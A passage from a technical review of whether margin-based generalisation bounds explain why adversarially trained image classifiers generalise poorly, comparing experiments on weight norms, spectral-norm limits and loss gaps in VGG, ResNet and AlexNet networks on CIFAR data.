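The measurements are more informative than the bound. Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks and compared ordinary with adversarial training at depths of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, using the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for both. They measured each network's training margin, which is the value that 5% of the training examples' margins fall below, and the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. Dividing the product by the margin gives the part of their bound that depends on training, and a larger ratio means a smaller normalised margin.

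On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave smaller margins, larger products of weight norms and wider generalisation gaps than standard training. The ratio of the norm product to the margin was larger for the adversarially trained network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the weight norms and a modest part to the margins. They got the same result when they measured the margin at the 1st or 3rd percentile.

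These results match the prediction, but the two sets of margins are not directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues measured margins on unaltered images for the ordinarily trained networks and on attacked images for the adversarially trained ones. Attacked images normally have lower margins, so some of the difference comes from the choice of images. Margins on attacked images are the right ones for explaining the robust gap, but the 2017 theorem uses margins on unaltered images for the ordinary gap, which grew from 10.45 to 26.34 points.

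The difference in the weights is also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues tried different strengths of weight decay, and the smallest product of norms they found was $6.01\times10^{12}$ after adversarial training and $1.90\times10^{12}$ after ordinary training. In a 19-layer network, this factor of 3.2 is an increase of only about 6% per layer. Zhang and Louis found far larger differences in the product of the spectral norms between runs with nearly the same test error. Their runs differed in learning rate and optimiser, while Xiao and colleagues kept both fixed, so the increase Xiao and colleagues found is probably a real effect of adversarial training. Still, a measure that can change so much without affecting the test error is weak evidence about the cause of a 16-point change.

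Adversarial training also gives the network a harder task. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small weights can't fit attacked images, so training has to find networks with large weights, which generalise poorly. But the harder task may cause both the larger weights and the wider gap, without the weights affecting the gap. Xiao and colleagues say that testing their hypothesis would require large-scale experiments.

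### Smaller margins with a smaller loss gap

In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) trained a 56-layer ResNet against adversarial changes of up to 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255 in each pixel value, then plotted the output margins of unaltered images. The larger the changes allowed in training, the more closely the margins clustered around zero, on both training and test images.

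Wen and colleagues argue that this clustering explains the drop in ordinary accuracy. If the network makes most of its predictions by a narrow margin, more test images fall slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. The table gives results on unaltered images for networks trained with a simpler one-step attack, which produced the same pattern. The loss gap is the average cross-entropy loss on test images minus the average on training images.

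| Attack size | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 loss gap | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 10.68% | 0.429 | 37.99% | 1.307 |
| 8/255 | 13.33% | 0.409 | 40.22% | 1.067 |
| 16/255 | 17.17% | 0.385 | 43.70% | 0.975 |

As the size of the attack increases, the test error rises but the gap between training and test loss shrinks. On CIFAR-10 the gap narrowed because the training loss rose more, from 0.038 to 0.252, than the test loss, which rose from 0.467 to 0.637. Wen and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as regularisation that goes too far.

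In Wen and colleagues' main experiments, the gap in error rates also shrank on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but it grew on CIFAR-10. The loss gap and the error gap can move in opposite directions because the loss also depends on how confident the network is when it is wrong. A network that makes more mistakes, each by a narrower margin, can have a lower test loss and a higher test error. Wen and colleagues consider the loss gap the better measure of generalisation here. However, the 2017 theorem limits the error rate, and the gap in error rates on CIFAR-10 grew, as the margin explanation predicts.

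They acknowledge that smaller margins alongside a smaller loss gap seem to contradict margin bounds, and reply that a bound describes the worst case and may be loose. A simpler answer is that they plotted raw output margins, which mean little without a measure of the weights. Their networks became less sensitive to changes in the input. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 4/255 raised the loss on test images by an average of 0.134 after training with attacks of that size, and by 0.089 after training with attacks of size 16/255. Input margins can grow while output margins shrink if the network becomes less sensitive to the input, and the networks trained with larger attacks did withstand attacks better.

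This flattening is compatible with the larger products of norms that Xiao and colleagues found. The product is an upper limit on the network's slope at any input, so it can grow while the network becomes flatter near the images, as in the example of the network with thresholds. Adversarial training can therefore enlarge the input margins of real images while reducing the margin divided by the product of norms.

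Wen and colleagues used a lower bound on the output margin to help choose what to measure. The bound, which runs in the opposite direction to the Lipschitz inequality, is the input margin multiplied by the smallest singular value of each layer. That value is the least that the layer's matrix stretches a vector, apart from directions it sends to zero. It is often close to zero, so the bound is weak. In their experiments, larger attacks made the singular values within most layers more alike, so the layers stretched different directions more evenly. They suggest that this flattening in all directions also removes differences between classes, but leave this to future work.

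### Limiting the norms directly

Switching from ordinary to adversarial training changes the weights, the margins and the task together. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the limits on the weights. Xiao and colleagues did this by comparing adversarial training with and without weight decay. Networks trained with weight decay had smaller products of norms and smaller robust gaps.

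But weight decay also made it harder to fit the attacked training images. The robust gap was narrowest at strengths between 0.003 and 0.007. From 0.006 upwards, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so more than 5% of the attacked training images were misclassified. At 0.009, both the training and test errors were 90%, no better than guessing, so the gap was small only because the network had learned nothing. A narrower gap is therefore useful evidence only if the robust test error also falls.

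Farnia and colleagues limited the spectral norms instead. Whenever a layer's spectral norm exceeded a chosen limit, they scaled down the layer's weights to bring the norm back to the limit. They tried four to six limits for each network and chose among them using 500 held-out images. The attacks on CIFAR-10 had a Euclidean length of 2.44, about 5% of the average length of an image.

Large spectral norms loosen their bound even more when an attack takes many steps. In the earlier example with five layers of spectral norm 2, the factor rises from about 199 for a one-step attack to about $4\times10^{25}$ for a 15-step attack with their ratio of step size to attack length. If every spectral norm is 1, the factor stays close to 1. The enormous factor is little evidence of how real networks behave, because it arises from the proof allowing each step to magnify the difference between two networks.

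Farnia and colleagues tested an AlexNet against three attacks on CIFAR-10. Limiting the spectral norms raised accuracy on attacked test images by 9 points for the one-step attack, 11 for the version with many small steps, and 4 for an attack that penalises large changes instead of forbidding them. For the one-step attack, training accuracy fell from 98% to 93% while test accuracy rose from 54% to 63%, narrowing the robust gap from 44 points to 30. Test accuracy improved in almost all of the 42 combinations of data set, network and training method they tried.

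Wen and colleagues found a related effect in a 56-layer ResNet. Without tight limits on the spectral norms, larger attacks in training widened the gap in ordinary error rates. As the researchers tightened the limits, this trend gradually reversed.

This is better evidence for the margin explanation than the comparison of ordinary and adversarial training, because the researchers changed the norms on purpose. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the normalised margin, because lower spectral norms also make a network's output less sensitive to changes in its input, which can directly make attacks on test images less effective. Farnia and colleagues found that limiting the norms made an AlexNet more robust even without adversarial training. The limits also make it harder to memorise labels. An AlexNet trained on attacked images fitted random labels only slightly later than one trained on unaltered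 images, but it had much more trouble fitting them once its spectral norms were limited. Because it could fit random labels without those limits, good results on attacked training images are not enough to show that a network has learned a real pattern.

In one of the same experiments, larger normalised margins made no difference to accuracy. When Farnia and colleagues limited the spectral norms of an AlexNet during ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the normalised margins grew and the margin bound became about 100 times tighter. With and without the limits, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 79%.
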